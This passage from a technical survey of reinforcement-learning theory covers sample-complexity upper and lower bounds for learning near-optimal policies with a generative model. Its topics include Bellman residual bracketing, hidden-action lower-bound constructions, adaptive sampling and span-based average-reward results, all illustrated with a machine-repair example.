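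| Li and colleagues | certainty equivalence with perturbed rewards | 1/(1−γ) | 10 | ln(SA/((1−γ)εδ)) |
| Zurek and Chen, earlier paper | certainty equivalence | 1/(1−γ) | 10 | ln³(SA/((1−γ)εδ)) |
| *Bellman Residual Bracketing* | certainty equivalence | 1/(1−γ) | 10 | ln(SA/δ) |

### Bracketing the Bellman residual

The remaining logarithm of the horizon came from the grid of values for u. Zurek and Chen replace the grid with two points.

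They first dispose of an easy case. If the estimated model has an optimal policy that doesn't take action a in state s, deleting a from s leaves V̂⋆ unchanged. The model without this action doesn't use the samples of (s, a), so Bernstein's inequality applies to its value function directly. In the other case a is the only best action in s, and V̂⋆ stays the same if the agent has to take a whenever it is in s. For this case they define two functions of u:

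φ(u) = (u − r(s, a))/γ − Σ P(s′ | s, a) V̂^(s,u)(s′),

φ̂(u) = (u − r(s, a))/γ − Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V̂^(s,u)(s′).

Each is a Bellman residual, a measure of how far u is from satisfying the Bellman equation at s. The function φ̂ is zero at û = V̂⋆(s). The function φ is zero at u₀, the value that s would have if the true probabilities of (s, a) replaced the estimated ones and all other estimates stayed the same. Subtracting the second definition from the first gives

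φ(u) − φ̂(u) = Σ (P̂ − P)V̂^(s,u).

At û, the function φ̂ is zero and V̂^(s,û) is V̂⋆. Hence φ(û) equals Σ (P̂ − P)V̂⋆, which is the one-step error we need to bound.

1. Both functions are strictly increasing. Raising u by x raises the first term by x/γ and the average value of the next state by at most x.
2. Choose a number B, about twice the bound that Bernstein's inequality gives for the error at u₀. Let u₋ and u₊ be the points where φ equals −B and B. They do not depend on the samples of (s, a).
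3. Apply Bernstein's inequality at u₋ and at u₊. With high probability, the error at each point is at most B in size, so φ̂(u₋) ≤ 0 ≤ φ̂(u₊).
4. Since φ̂ is increasing and is zero at û, the point û lies between u₋ and u₊.
5. Since φ is increasing too, φ(û) lies between −B and B.

The machine example illustrates the argument numerically. Suppose the owner of a worn machine must repair it, the true success rate is 0.2, and the estimated rate is 0.1. A healthy machine is worth 10, so φ(u) = u/0.9 − 2 − 0.8u and φ̂(u) = u/0.9 − 1 − 0.9u. Let B be 0.6.

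| u | φ(u) | φ̂(u) |
|---|---|---|
| u₋ = 4.50 | −0.60 | −0.05 |
| û = 4.74 | −0.53 | 0 |
| u₀ = 6.43 | 0 | 0.36 |
| u₊ = 8.36 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The estimated model assigns a worn machine a value of 4.74 and shifts a probability of 0.1 to it from a state worth 10, so its one-step error is −0.1 × 5.26 = −0.53. This is the value of φ at û, and it lies within the bounds of ±0.6. The proof only has to show that û lies between the two endpoints. Two applications of Bernstein's inequality are enough to show this for any horizon and any tolerance.

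Steps 2 and 3 need one more argument, because B uses the variance of V̂^(s,u₀), while the errors at u₋ and u₊ depend on the variances of other value functions. Zurek and Chen prove that the standard deviation of V̂^(s,u) − V̂^(s,v) is at most γ/(2√(1−γ)) times the difference in φ, a factor of 1.42 for γ = 0.9. For the machine, when u rises by 1, the standard deviation of the change in value is 0.40, close to the bound of 0.44. Using the distance between the values of u would give a weaker bound, because that distance can be as large as γ/(1−γ) times the difference in φ, a factor of 9. With the smaller factor, the inequality holds from about 1/(1−γ) samples per pair, whereas the larger one would require 1/(1−γ)².

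The paper also handles the mismatch between models more simply. By the Bellman equation, the discounted average value of the next state equals V − r, up to the one-step error. If we substitute this into the variance formula and add up the variances along a trajectory, the squared values at successive steps largely cancel. The sum is then of order 1/(1−γ)², even if the visits come from one model and the values from the other. The whole theorem follows from two Bernstein-type inequalities, one for π⋆ with V⋆ and one for π̂ with V̂⋆.

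### What the theorem requires in practice

The theorem in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* states that, with probability at least 1−δ,

value gap ≤ 37√(ln(16SA/δ)/((1−γ)³n)).

The same bound holds for the error in Q̂⋆. It covers every policy whose value in the estimated model is within 1/((1−γ)n) of the best, so the agent may solve the model approximately. Solving for n gives

n ≥ 1369 ln(16SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²).

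In the running example, the logarithm is 11.76 and the requirement is about 16.1 million samples per pair, or 6.4 billion in total. The permitted planning error is then 6 × 10⁻⁷, which value iteration is guaranteed to reach after 186 sweeps.

The transition guarantee requires 1.27 million samples per pair for the same gap. The sharper analysis requires almost thirteen times as many, because its constant of 1369 more than offsets the factor of 10 it removes. Part of this constant comes from rounding. An intermediate bound in the proof gives about 12.9 million samples per pair for the value gap alone. The table compares the requirements when the tolerance is always a tenth of the maximum value.

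| States | γ | ε | Transition guarantee | V⋆ guarantee | *Bellman Residual Bracketing* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.27 million | 15.7 million | 16.1 million |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 113 million | 23.1 million | 22.4 million |
| 100 | 0.99 | 10 | 153 million | 190 billion | 161 million |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 10 | 13.6 billion | 280 billion | 224 million |
| 100 | 0.999 | 100 | 15.6 billion | 1.9 quadrillion | 1.61 billion |

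Whether the transition guarantee or the new theorem needs fewer samples doesn't depend on ε, because both requirements are proportional to 1/ε². With 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the new theorem needs fewer samples once there are more than about 1,770 states if γ is 0.9, or about 106 states if γ is 0.99. With 100 states, it needs fewer once the effective horizon exceeds about 105. This threshold rises to about 220 for the version of the transition guarantee that bounds the errors for π⋆ and π̂ separately. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound therefore still give the smallest sample requirement for a small environment with a short horizon.

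The constants also affect when the agent needs fewer samples than the model has parameters. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the theorem's n falls below S at about 33 million states, only slightly earlier than the 36 million for the V⋆ guarantee. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, the difference is large, with about 370 million states for the theorem and 630 billion for the V⋆ guarantee.

A refinement in the same paper replaces one factor of the horizon with the range of V⋆, the difference between the highest and lowest optimal values across states. If this range is 1 in the running example instead of the possible 10, about 6.6 million samples per pair are enough. The agent doesn't need to know the range to benefit. The range is small even when γ is close to 1 if the agent can always get from a bad state to a good one in a few steps, which makes the refinement useful for long-run average reward.

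### A cubic rate from whole returns

The analysis in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* obtains a cubic dependence on the horizon without using variances. It treats the estimated model as an average over the deterministic worlds introduced earlier, each H steps long. It builds on the trajectory tree method, which draws random trees of possible futures, with one sampled next state for each action at each node, and evaluates every policy on the same set of trees.

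Certainty equivalence never builds such trees, but its worlds serve the same purpose because each sample occurs in the same number of them. Exactly 1/n of the worlds use a given sample of (s, a) at the first step. Working backwards from the last step shows that a policy's average return over all worlds satisfies the Bellman equation of the estimated model.

To apply Hoeffding's inequality, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues write this average as an average over batches, where the worlds within a batch share no samples. Each world uses H different samples of each pair, so a batch contains n/H worlds. The batches depend on one another, but the exponential function in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality is convex, so the single-batch bound on the probability of a large error also holds for the average over batches. The result is Hoeffding's inequality with n/H samples in place of n.

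Squaring the range of a return gives two factors of the horizon H, and replacing n with n/H gives the third. The proof does not need the law of total variance because it never splits a return into steps, so it has no errors from different steps to add up. It also assumes less about rewards, since single rewards may be large or negative as long as the discounted sum always lies in a known interval.

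In full, the number of samples per pair that suffices is

n = H × max{32 ln(S·A^S/δ)/((1−γ)²ε²), 8SA(H−1)/((1−γ)ε)},

with both terms inside the braces rounded up. In the running example the first term gives the earlier figure of 17 million samples per pair, and the second gives the 43 million that keep biased worlds rare. With that many samples, such worlds make up at most 1.25% of the total and change a policy's average return by at most 0.125.

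The rate is cubic, up to a logarithm, only when δ is so small that ln(1/δ) dominates. In the running example, the first term exceeds the second only when δ is below about 10⁻⁹⁴. For larger δ, the number of states matters more, because both terms grow with S.

However, the coefficient of ln(1/δ) is small. In the running example, it is less than a tenth of the 1.37 million in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, so the whole-return bound requires fewer samples than that theorem when δ is below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

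## What no method can beat

A minimax lower bound gives a number of samples that every method needs, whereas the guarantees so far give a number that is enough. Any method that uses fewer samples than the lower bound, however much computation it uses, has a value gap exceeding ε with probability greater than δ in at least one environment of a given class.

No single environment is hard for every method, because a method that ignores the data and always returns the same policy is perfect wherever that policy is optimal. Proofs of limits that apply to every method therefore use a family of environments with different optimal policies, and show that a small dataset looks much the same in all of them. Any policy a method returns from such a dataset is wrong for at least one environment in the family.

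### A state that pays until the agent leaves it

Azar and colleagues built their 2012 lower bound on states that give a reward of 1 at every step. After each step the agent stays in the state with probability p, and otherwise it moves to an end state that gives 0 forever. The state's value V satisfies the Bellman equation V = 1 + γpV, so V = 1/(1−γp). Until then, the best lower bound grew only with the square of the effective horizon, while the best upper bound for estimating Q⋆ grew with its fourth power.

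The derivative of the value with respect to p is γ/(1−γp)². At p = γ this equals γ/((1+γ)²(1−γ)²), which is about a quarter of 1/(1−γ)² when γ is close to 1. For γ = 0.9 the derivative is 24.9, so raising p by 0.01 raises the value by about 0.25. The two factors of the horizon, 1/(1−γ), have the same causes as in the simulation lemma.

The agent estimates p by the fraction of n samples that stay. This fraction has variance p(1−p)/n, which at p = γ is γ(1−γ)/n. Departures are rare when γ is close to 1, so the estimate is more precise than for a fair coin, and this removes one factor of the horizon. The standard error of the estimated value is about the rate of change times the standard error of p. It equals ε when

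n = (rate of change)² × p(1−p)/ε² = γ³/((1+γ)⁴(1−γ)³ε²) for p = γ.

Squaring the rate gives the fourth power of the horizon, and the variance reduces this to the third power. For ε = 1, the formula gives 56 samples if γ is 0.9 and about 62,000 if γ is 0.99. The table covers other values of p when γ = 0.9.

| Staying probability p | Value | Rate of change, γ/(1−γp)² | Samples for a standard error of 1 |
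|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 24.9 | 56 |
| 0.963 | 7.50 | 50.6 | 91 |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 75.8 | 57 |
| 0.999 | 9.91 | 88.4 | 8 |

The hardest case is a p between the extremes, because the value barely depends on p when p is small, and the estimate of p is very precise when p is almost 1. Azar and colleagues chose p = (4γ−1)/(3γ), which is 0.963 here and almost exactly the hardest value of p.

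### Hiding the best action

A standard error alone is not a proof, and a state with only one action offers no choice. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen add many ordinary actions and hide one good action among them. Their construction works as follows, with numbers chosen to suit the running example.

Of the 100 states, 99 give a reward of 1 at every step whatever the agent does, and the last is the end state. In each of these 99 states, action 1 stays with probability 20/21, which gives a value of 7 if the agent always takes it. The other three actions stay with probability 25/27, which gives a value of 6, except for one hidden action in one state, which stays with probability 35/36 and gives a value of 8. The hidden action can be any of 99 × 3 = 297 state-action pairs, so there are 297 environments. The tolerance is slightly below 1, so a loss of 1 counts as a failure.

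1. A deterministic policy succeeds only if it takes the hidden action in that action's state and action 1 in all other paying states. Any other choice loses at least 1 somewhere. A successful policy therefore reveals which of the 297 environments the agent is in.
2. The data from two of these environments differ only in the samples of their two hidden pairs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how strongly such samples favour the truth. If the true probability is p, one sample favours it over q by p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)) on average, in units of log-likelihood. Here this is 0.0202 for one of the two pairs and 0.0275 for the other. With n samples of each, the total is 0.0477n.
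3. Suppose a method succeeds with probability at least 0.95 in all 297 environments. In any one of them, it then names the 296 wrong pairs with a total probability of at most 0.05, or 0.00017 each on average. Yet it must name each of these pairs with probability 0.95 when that pair is the hidden one.
4. Processing data cannot increase the divergence between two environments. Raising a probability from 0.00017 to 0.95 takes a divergence of at least 0.95 × ln(296/0.05) − 0.20 = 8.05, so 0.0477n must be at least 8.05, and n at least 169.

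Action 1 is needed because a deterministic policy picks an action in every state. Without it, a policy could try one candidate in each of the 99 states without penalty, so we could not tell from the policy which one the data support.

The factor SA comes from the number of pairs that could be the hidden one. Samples of one pair contain no information about another, so the agent needs an average of 169 samples for each of the 297 candidates, about 50,000 in total, even if it divides them unequally. The logarithm comes from the number of false candidates. If only two pairs could be the hidden one, a divergence of 2.65 and 56 samples of each would satisfy the same inequality. With 296 ordinary pairs, some will look unusually good by chance, and the agent needs more samples to rule them all out. The construction shows that the logarithm is necessary when the number of samples per pair is fixed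 in advance, so in that case it is not just an artifact of the union bound used to prove the upper bounds.

For general γ, Zurek and Chen let ordinary actions stay with probability γ, and raise this by (1−γ)²x/2 for action 1 and by (1−γ)²x for the hidden action, for some number x. The values then differ by about x/8 for γ close to 1, and the divergence per sample is at most 4(1−γ)³x². The resulting theorem requires a total of at least

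SA ln(SA/(8δ)) / (96 × 729 × (1−γ)³ε²)

samples for a value gap of at most ε. It applies if γ is at least 1/2, there are at least three actions, δ is at most 1/4 and ε is at most 1/(54(1−γ)). Together with the upper bound in the same paper, it settles the rate for samples allotted in advance.

### Samplers that adapt

An agent with a generative model doesn't have to fix in advance how many times it samples each state-action pair. It can draw a few samples of each pair, drop the pairs that look ordinary, and use its remaining samples on those still in doubt. A lower bound that also covers such agents is harder to prove.

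Azar and colleagues proved their lower bound for any way of choosing samples. They considered estimating Q⋆ in environments where each state-action pair leads to its own rewarding state, and the probability of staying there is either p or slightly higher. They first showed that with too few samples of one rewarding state, the estimated value is off by more than ε with at least a certain probability. They then extended this to many pairs. If the agent undersamples a sixth of all pairs, and the errors at these pairs are independent, it is unlikely to estimate all of them well. This second step puts SA inside the logarithm.

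For years, researchers measured their methods against this result. Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2018), for example, used it in *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* to show that their method was optimal up to logarithmic factors. But Zurek and Chen examined the longer 2013 version of the proof and found gaps in its second step.

- The proof assumes that the estimate for one pair might as well use only that pair's samples. In the environments as stated, however, all pairs share the same staying probability, so an agent could pool its samples and learn this one number much faster.
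- The proof treats errors at different pairs as independent once the sample counts are known, which can be false if the agent adapts. Suppose it samples two paying states in turn and stops at the third departure. Given the final counts, one more departure from the first state means one fewer from the second.

Later proofs confirm the cubic dependence on the horizon, but not the factor ln(SA/δ) for agents that adapt. Chen and colleagues still credit the 2013 paper with a tight bound that covers online data and extends to policy learning, but their own theorem assumes the same number of samples for every state-action pair.

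Sidford and colleagues also argued that a lower bound on the samples needed to estimate Q⋆ applies to learning a near-optimal policy. An agent that has learned such a policy can evaluate it with further samples to estimate Q⋆. Zurek and Chen object that this evaluation may take about as many samples as the lower bound, and subtracting those samples from the bound can leave only a weak bound for learning the policy.

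The strongest lower bound they list for adaptive agents comes from *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (Feng, Yin and Yang, 2019), which studies an agent that starts with a roughly correct model. If all actions look equally good in that model, the model doesn't help, and the agent needs on the order of SA ln(1/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) samples when ε and δ are small enough. This bound has the right dependence on S, A, the horizon and ε outside the logarithm, but its logarithm is ln(1/δ) rather than ln(SA/δ).

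It is not yet known which logarithm is correct for adaptive sampling. The two differ by a factor of 3 in the running example and by a factor of 6 with a million states. The single-state case suggests that adapting could help. For a multi-armed bandit, which has one state, K actions and no later consequences, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a lower bound of order K ln(1/δ)/ε². Methods that repeatedly discard the worse half of the actions achieve this rate, without K inside the logarithm. The saving may be smaller with many states, because the agent has to choose well in all of them at once.

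### The size of the constants

Upper and lower bounds that "match up to constants" can still be far apart. The table gives the constants in results with a cubic horizon factor, where the number of samples per pair is the constant times the logarithm, divided by (1−γ)³ε².

| Result | Task | Constant | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues, upper bound | estimate Q⋆ | 68 | ln(12SA/δ) |
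| Azar and colleagues, lower bound | estimate Q⋆ | 1/8,100 | ln(SA/(72δ)) |
| Chen and colleagues, lower bound | learn a policy | 1/4,096 | ln(SA/4) |
| *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, upper bound | learn a policy | 1,369 | ln(16SA/δ) |
| *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, lower bound | learn a policy | 1/69,984 | ln(SA/(8δ)) |

The constants in the upper and lower bounds in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* differ by a factor of 1,369 × 96 × 729, or about 10⁸. The lower bound doesn't cover the running example's target, because for γ = 0.9 it applies only to gaps of at most 0.185. For a gap of 0.18, the lower bound is 3 samples per pair and the upper bound is 497 million.

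Most of this factor comes from the proofs. The 729 is the square of 27, which is the product of a factor of 3 that allows for policies that choose actions at random and a factor of 9 that relates x to the difference in value. Part of the 96 comes from replacing (S−1)(A−1) with SA/4, although 297 of the 400 pairs in the running example are candidates. Chen and colleagues obtain a larger lower bound, which doesn't depend on δ, by considering only deterministic policies, equal sampling and a failure probability of 1/4. By their bound, 34 samples per pair are too few for a gap of 0.18.

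Using exact probabilities, as in the 297 environments above, narrows the range much further. For a gap of just under 1 with δ = 0.05, no method that returns a deterministic policy and samples all pairs equally can guarantee success with fewer than 169 samples per pair. The smallest guarantee in the earlier sections requires about 594,000, which is about 3,500 times as many. In the 297 environments, certainty equivalence needs far fewer samples than its guarantee requires. It only has to rank the actions in each state by how often they stayed, and by the normal approximation, about 2,100 samples per pair are enough to get every state right with probability 0.95. Harder environments may exist, but nobody has shown that any of them requires hundreds of thousands of samples per pair.

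Someone planning an experiment can therefore use the theory for ratios but not for absolute numbers. In the worst case, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of samples needed by four, and doubling the effective horizon at the same tolerance multiplies it by eight. Simulating environments that resemble the real one, or running a pilot and testing the learned policy on fresh samples, gives a better estimate of the absolute number. An upper bound is still useful when a guarantee has to hold without any knowledge of the particular environment, but it may require thousands of times more data than necessary. A lower bound can show that a sample size is too small for a guarantee over the whole class, but not that it is too small for the environment at hand.

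### Why a typical environment may be easier

The 297 environments are hard because they combine four conditions: the actions differ in value by just over the tolerance, the staying probability is close to γ, leaving a good state is irreversible, and any pair might be the exception. Real environments may meet none of them.

Suppose that in each of the 99 states that give reward, the best action keeps the agent there with probability 0.95 and each of the other three actions does so with probability 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the 297 comparisons, 43 samples per state-action pair are then enough to find the optimal policy with probability at least 0.95. This is well below 169, but it doesn't contradict the lower bound, which only implies that 43 samples are too few for some problem in the class.

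Learning also takes far fewer samples when the agent can return from the bad state. If it returns with probability 0.5 at each step, leaving the good state loses about 2 units of value instead of up to 100. With γ = p = 0.99, estimating the value of the good state to within a standard error of 1 then takes about 350 samples instead of 62,000. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) proves more generally that the cubic lower bound does not apply to such environments, which is important for long-run average reward.

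An approximate model known in advance can also reduce the number of samples needed. Feng and colleagues show that if the model's rewards are within β of the truth, and its transition probabilities are within β in L1 distance, its optimal action values are off by at most β/(1−γ)². For γ = 0.9 and β = 0.001, that error is at most 0.1, so in each state the agent can discard every action that the model values more than 0.2 below the best one. The number of samples then grows with the number of remaining state-action pairs instead of SA.

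In *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes*, Al Marjani and Proutiere (2020) derived a lower bound on the number of samples an agent with a generative model needs in a particular environment. The bound depends on how much worse each action is than the best one, and on the variance of the next state's value. Finding the ideal division of samples requires solving a difficult optimisation problem, so they used an explicit approximation and designed an algorithm that follows this approximation as data come in. Because their goal is the exactly optimal policy, the lower bound grows without limit as the two best actions in a state approach a tie.

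Rarely visited states matter less if the agent has a fixed starting state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a state where two actions are hard to tell apart then adds to the sample complexity only in proportion to how often any policy reaches it. The value gap used here is measured at the worst state, so a state's contribution does not shrink when it is rarely visited.

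Methods designed for the worst case can use far more samples than necessary on easy problems, and better analysis would not change this, according to earlier work cited in *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* (2022). For instance, certainty equivalence with equal sampling keeps sampling an action long after it is clearly inferior. Adaptive methods avoid this but have other weaknesses. According to *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026), earlier algorithms for identifying a good policy either took too much computation, used more samples than necessary when δ was very small, or borrowed their sampling rules from methods designed to collect reward while learning.

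## Long-run average reward and fixed-length tasks

Every sample requirement so far grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In the running example, the theorem in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* requires 16.1 million samples per state-action pair. If γ rises to 0.9999 and the tolerance stays at a tenth of the maximum value, the requirement rises to 16.1 billion. Yet agents can learn many tasks that have no discounting, such as keeping a machine productive for years. The general bounds also cover environments in which one wrong step ruins all future reward. If the agent can recover from a wrong step, it loses about the same amount of reward however far ahead it looks.

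### Average reward, bias and span

The average reward of a policy, or its gain, is the limit of its expected reward per step as the number of steps grows. Suppose the machine from the first section can now wear out, and a healthy machine becomes worn with probability 0.05 on each step it runs. If the owner always repairs a worn machine, it stays healthy for an average of 20 steps and then takes an average of 5 steps to repair. In the long run, the owner earns a reward of 1 on 20 of every 25 steps, so the average reward is 0.8. An owner who never repairs the machine gets an average reward of 0.5.

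The average reward is 0.8 whether the machine starts healthy or worn. The bias function h(s) measures the effect of the starting state s as the expected total amount by which the rewards from s onwards exceed the average reward ρ. It satisfies its own Bellman equation, ρ + h(s) = r + Σ P h(s′). For a worn machine under repair, this gives 0.8 + h(worn) = 0.2 h(healthy) + 0.8 h(worn), so h(healthy) is 4 more than h(worn). An owner who starts with a worn machine therefore earns 4 less in total, however long the machine is in use.

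The span is the difference between the largest and smallest bias under the optimal policy, and it is 4 here. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) describes it as the largest gap in cumulative reward between any two starting states. The table shows the machine's optimal discounted values.

| γ | Effective horizon | Value if healthy | Value if worn | Difference |
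|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.62 | 5.54 | 3.08 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 80.8 | 76.9 | 3.88 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 800.8 | 796.8 | 3.99 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 8,000.8 | 7,996.8 | 4.00 |

The values grow in proportion to the effective horizon, but the difference between them never exceeds 4. But in the environments used to prove the cubic lower bound, an agent that leaves a rewarding state can never return, and the loss grows with the effective horizon.

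The diameter D measures how hard it is to travel between states. It is the average number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that average is largest. The machine takes an average of 5 steps to get from worn to healthy and 20 from healthy to worn, so the diameter is 20. The span is never larger than the diameter, because an agent in a bad state can travel to a good one and loses at most 1 unit of reward per step on the way. The span can be far smaller than the diameter. If a healthy machine wears out with a probability of one in a million per step, the diameter is a million, but the span is about 5.

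The diameter is infinite if there is a state that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. The span is still finite as long as the agent can travel between any two of the remaining states. Such environments are called weakly communicating, and the span results below assume this property.

### Why the span can replace the effective horizon

An error in the model matters because it gives the wrong probabilities for the next state. If the values of all states lie within 4 of each other, mistaking one next state for another changes the value by at most 4. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) studies policies that have to work even if the transition probabilities change. It shows that moving a probability of up to σ for each state-action pair lowers the best achievable average reward by at most σ times the span, which is the difference between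 the highest and lowest state values. Suppose the machine's probability of wearing out rises from 0.05 to 0.06 and the success rate of a repair falls from 0.2 to 0.19. The average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.76, a loss of exactly 0.01 × 4. With γ = 0.999, the simulation lemma would guarantee only that this loss is at most about 10 per step, although no reward exceeds 1.

The span also limits the effect of sampling error. The earlier cubic bound came from the variance of the return, which can be of order 1/(1−γ)². *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* improves on this when the span is at most H and the effective horizon is at least H. The optimal value of a state is roughly ρ/(1−γ) + h(s), and the first term is the same for every state. The argument then goes as follows:

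1. Divide the trajectory into stretches of H steps. The rewards within a stretch add up to at most H, and the value of the state at its end varies by an amount of order H. Each stretch therefore contributes a variance of order H² at most.
2. Because of discounting, only about 1/(H(1−γ)) stretches matter.
3. The variance of the whole return is therefore at most of order H/(1−γ).

For a machine that starts healthy, the variance is about 51 with γ = 0.99 and 554 with γ = 0.999. It grows about tenfold when the horizon grows tenfold, while the largest possible variance grows a hundredfold. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of samples sufficient for a discounted gap of ε falls from SA/((1−γ)³ε²) to SAH/((1−γ)²ε²).

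The learned policy's values may vary more than the optimal ones, so the paper bounds their variance in terms of H and the policy's value gap. The gap then appears on both sides of an inequality, which the paper solves for the gap.

### Solving an average-reward task with a discount factor

The most common way to learn a policy with a high average reward is to estimate the model, choose a γ close to 1, and find the optimal policy of the estimated model for that γ. If γ is too small, this policy can have a low average reward. For example, if the machine's owner plans with an effective horizon below about 7.7, the benefits of a repair seem to come too late to justify it, so the owner runs the worn machine forever and loses 0.3 at every step.

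A lemma that *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* takes from a 2022 paper by Wang and co-authors separates two sources of loss. If a policy has a discounted value gap of g, its average reward falls short of the best by at most

8H(1−γ) + 3(1−γ)g.

The first term is the price of discounting in a task that has none. The second is the price of sampling error. With n samples per state-action pair, g is of order √(HL/n)/(1−γ), where L is a logarithm. After multiplication by 1−γ, the discount factor cancels and leaves √(HL/n). The effective horizon therefore only has to be long enough for H(1−γ) to be no larger than this. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* uses

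1/(1−γ) = √(nH/log(8SA/δ)).

At this horizon the bound on g is of order H. The guarantee in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* covers only gaps up to H, so the argument would not work with a much longer horizon.

The effective horizon doubles whenever the amount of data quadruples. With 100 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and H = 10, an agent with 100,000 samples per pair plans with an effective horizon of 301, and an agent with 400,000 samples plans with one of 601. (Lowering γ to limit overfitting is the subject of the next section.)

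With this choice, the theorem in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* guarantees that the average reward falls short by at most

802√(H log(8SA/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1−δ. The running example's target corresponds to a shortfall of 0.1 per step. For H = 10, this takes 7.1 billion samples per pair. The number is finite although the task never ends, but it is also much larger than in the discounted example, mainly because of the constant 802, which Zurek and Chen did not try to reduce.

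### From ε⁻³ to ε⁻²

*Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs* (2021) introduced the reduction to a discounted task. Its bound depends on a mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting state hardly affects where the agent is. This time must be finite for every policy, which rules out any environment where some policy alternates forever between two states. Wang and co-authors replaced the mixing time with the span. Both papers' bounds on the number of samples are proportional to 1/ε³, where ε is now the tolerated loss of average reward.

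The third power came from applying the general discounted bound. The lemma allows a discounted gap as large as H if 1/(1−γ) = H/ε. Substituting these values into the two bounds gives

- SA × (H/ε)³/H² = SAH/ε³ from the general bound;
- SAH × (H/ε)²/H² = SAH/ε² from the span-based bound.

*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* thus obtained a sample bound that scales as ε⁻² without changing the reduction. For a tolerance of 0.01, this lowers the bound by a factor of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

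Because the effective horizon grows with n, a logarithm of the horizon in the discounted bound becomes a logarithm of 1/ε in the average-reward bound. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* removes this extra logarithm by using the residual bracketing described earlier, which works without a logarithm of the horizon. The paper also proves a lower bound with the remaining logarithm, ln(SA/δ), for samples allotted in advance. The minimax number of samples is therefore SAH ln(SA/δ)/ε², up to a constant, when the span is at least 1.

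### What the agent has to know in advance

The formula for γ contains H, so the agent needs an upper bound on the span before it plans. No method can estimate the span from data to within a constant factor using a number of samples polynomial in S, A and the span.

An example shows why the span is hard to estimate. An agent in state A can stay there and earn 0.5 per step, or try to reach a group of states B. Each attempt earns nothing and succeeds with probability 0.001. From B, the agent can return to A in one step. If the average reward in B is 0.501 per step, going there is best in the long run. An agent that starts in A then earns about 500 less in total than one that starts in B, so the span is about 500. If the average reward in B is 0.499, the agent should stay in A, and the span is at most about 1. The average reward in B may depend on a transition probability that takes a huge number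 of samples to estimate accurately, and the agent would need all of them just to tell a span of 500 from a span of 1.

Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, found a way to reach the SAH/ε² rate without estimating the span. Their agent

1. tries every effective horizon that is a power of 2 between √n and n, which means ten horizons from 1,024 to 524,288 if n is a million;
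2. computes a near-optimal policy of the estimated model for each horizon;
3. calculates a lower bound on that policy's true average reward, equal to 1−γ times its lowest estimated value minus a penalty that grows with the range of the estimated values;
4. uses the policy with the highest lower bound.

The agent also gets a guaranteed lower bound on its average reward. If it has a target ε instead of a fixed dataset size, it keeps doubling the number of samples until upper and lower bounds on the average reward are within ε of each other. The logarithmic factor is then larger, the cube of a logarithm that includes H and 1/ε.

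A second algorithm in the same paper penalises the span of each candidate policy directly. In the example, the policy that always stays in A has a span of about 1 and loses at most 0.001 per step. For a tolerance of 0.01, the guarantee then requires hundreds of times fewer samples than one based on the optimal policy's span of 500, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Simpler methods also work without knowledge of H, but have weaker guarantees. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) shows that setting the effective horizon to √n gives a rate of SAH²/ε², because the loss from discounting is then of order H/√n and falls to ε only when n is of order H²/ε². *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* (2025) gives a method that achieves the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, without building a model, and includes a rule for when to stop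 sampling.

The agent can also drop the discount factor altogether and maximise the average reward in the estimated model. Zurek and Chen's 2024 paper proves a rate of SAD/ε² for a modified version of this method. It adds small random amounts to the rewards and, at each step of the estimated model, returns the agent to one fixed state with a small probability. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* proves the rate for the unmodified method, provided the agent breaks ties between policies with the same average reward by choosing one with the highest bias. If the agent can travel between all states, the shortfall is at most

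54√(D log(24S³A/δ)/n),

and the agent doesn't need to know D. In general, D cannot give way to the span here, because the estimated model may favour a policy with a much larger span than the optimal one.

In the running example, a shortfall of 0.1 takes about 6.2 million samples per pair for each unit of the diameter D, or 62 million if D is 10. The span theorem requires 7.1 billion if H is 10. Because of the constants, the span theorem needs fewer samples only if D is more than 114 times H. This is true of the machine that wears out once in a million steps, but not of the one with a diameter of 20.

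The table lists total sample requirements without constants and logarithms. In the first row, τ is the longest mixing time of any policy.

| Result | Samples in total | Must be known |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs* | SAτ/ε³ | τ |
| Wang and co-authors, 2022 | SAH/ε³ | H |
| *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* | SAH/ε² | H |
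| Zurek and Chen, 2024, horizon √n | SAH²/ε² | nothing |
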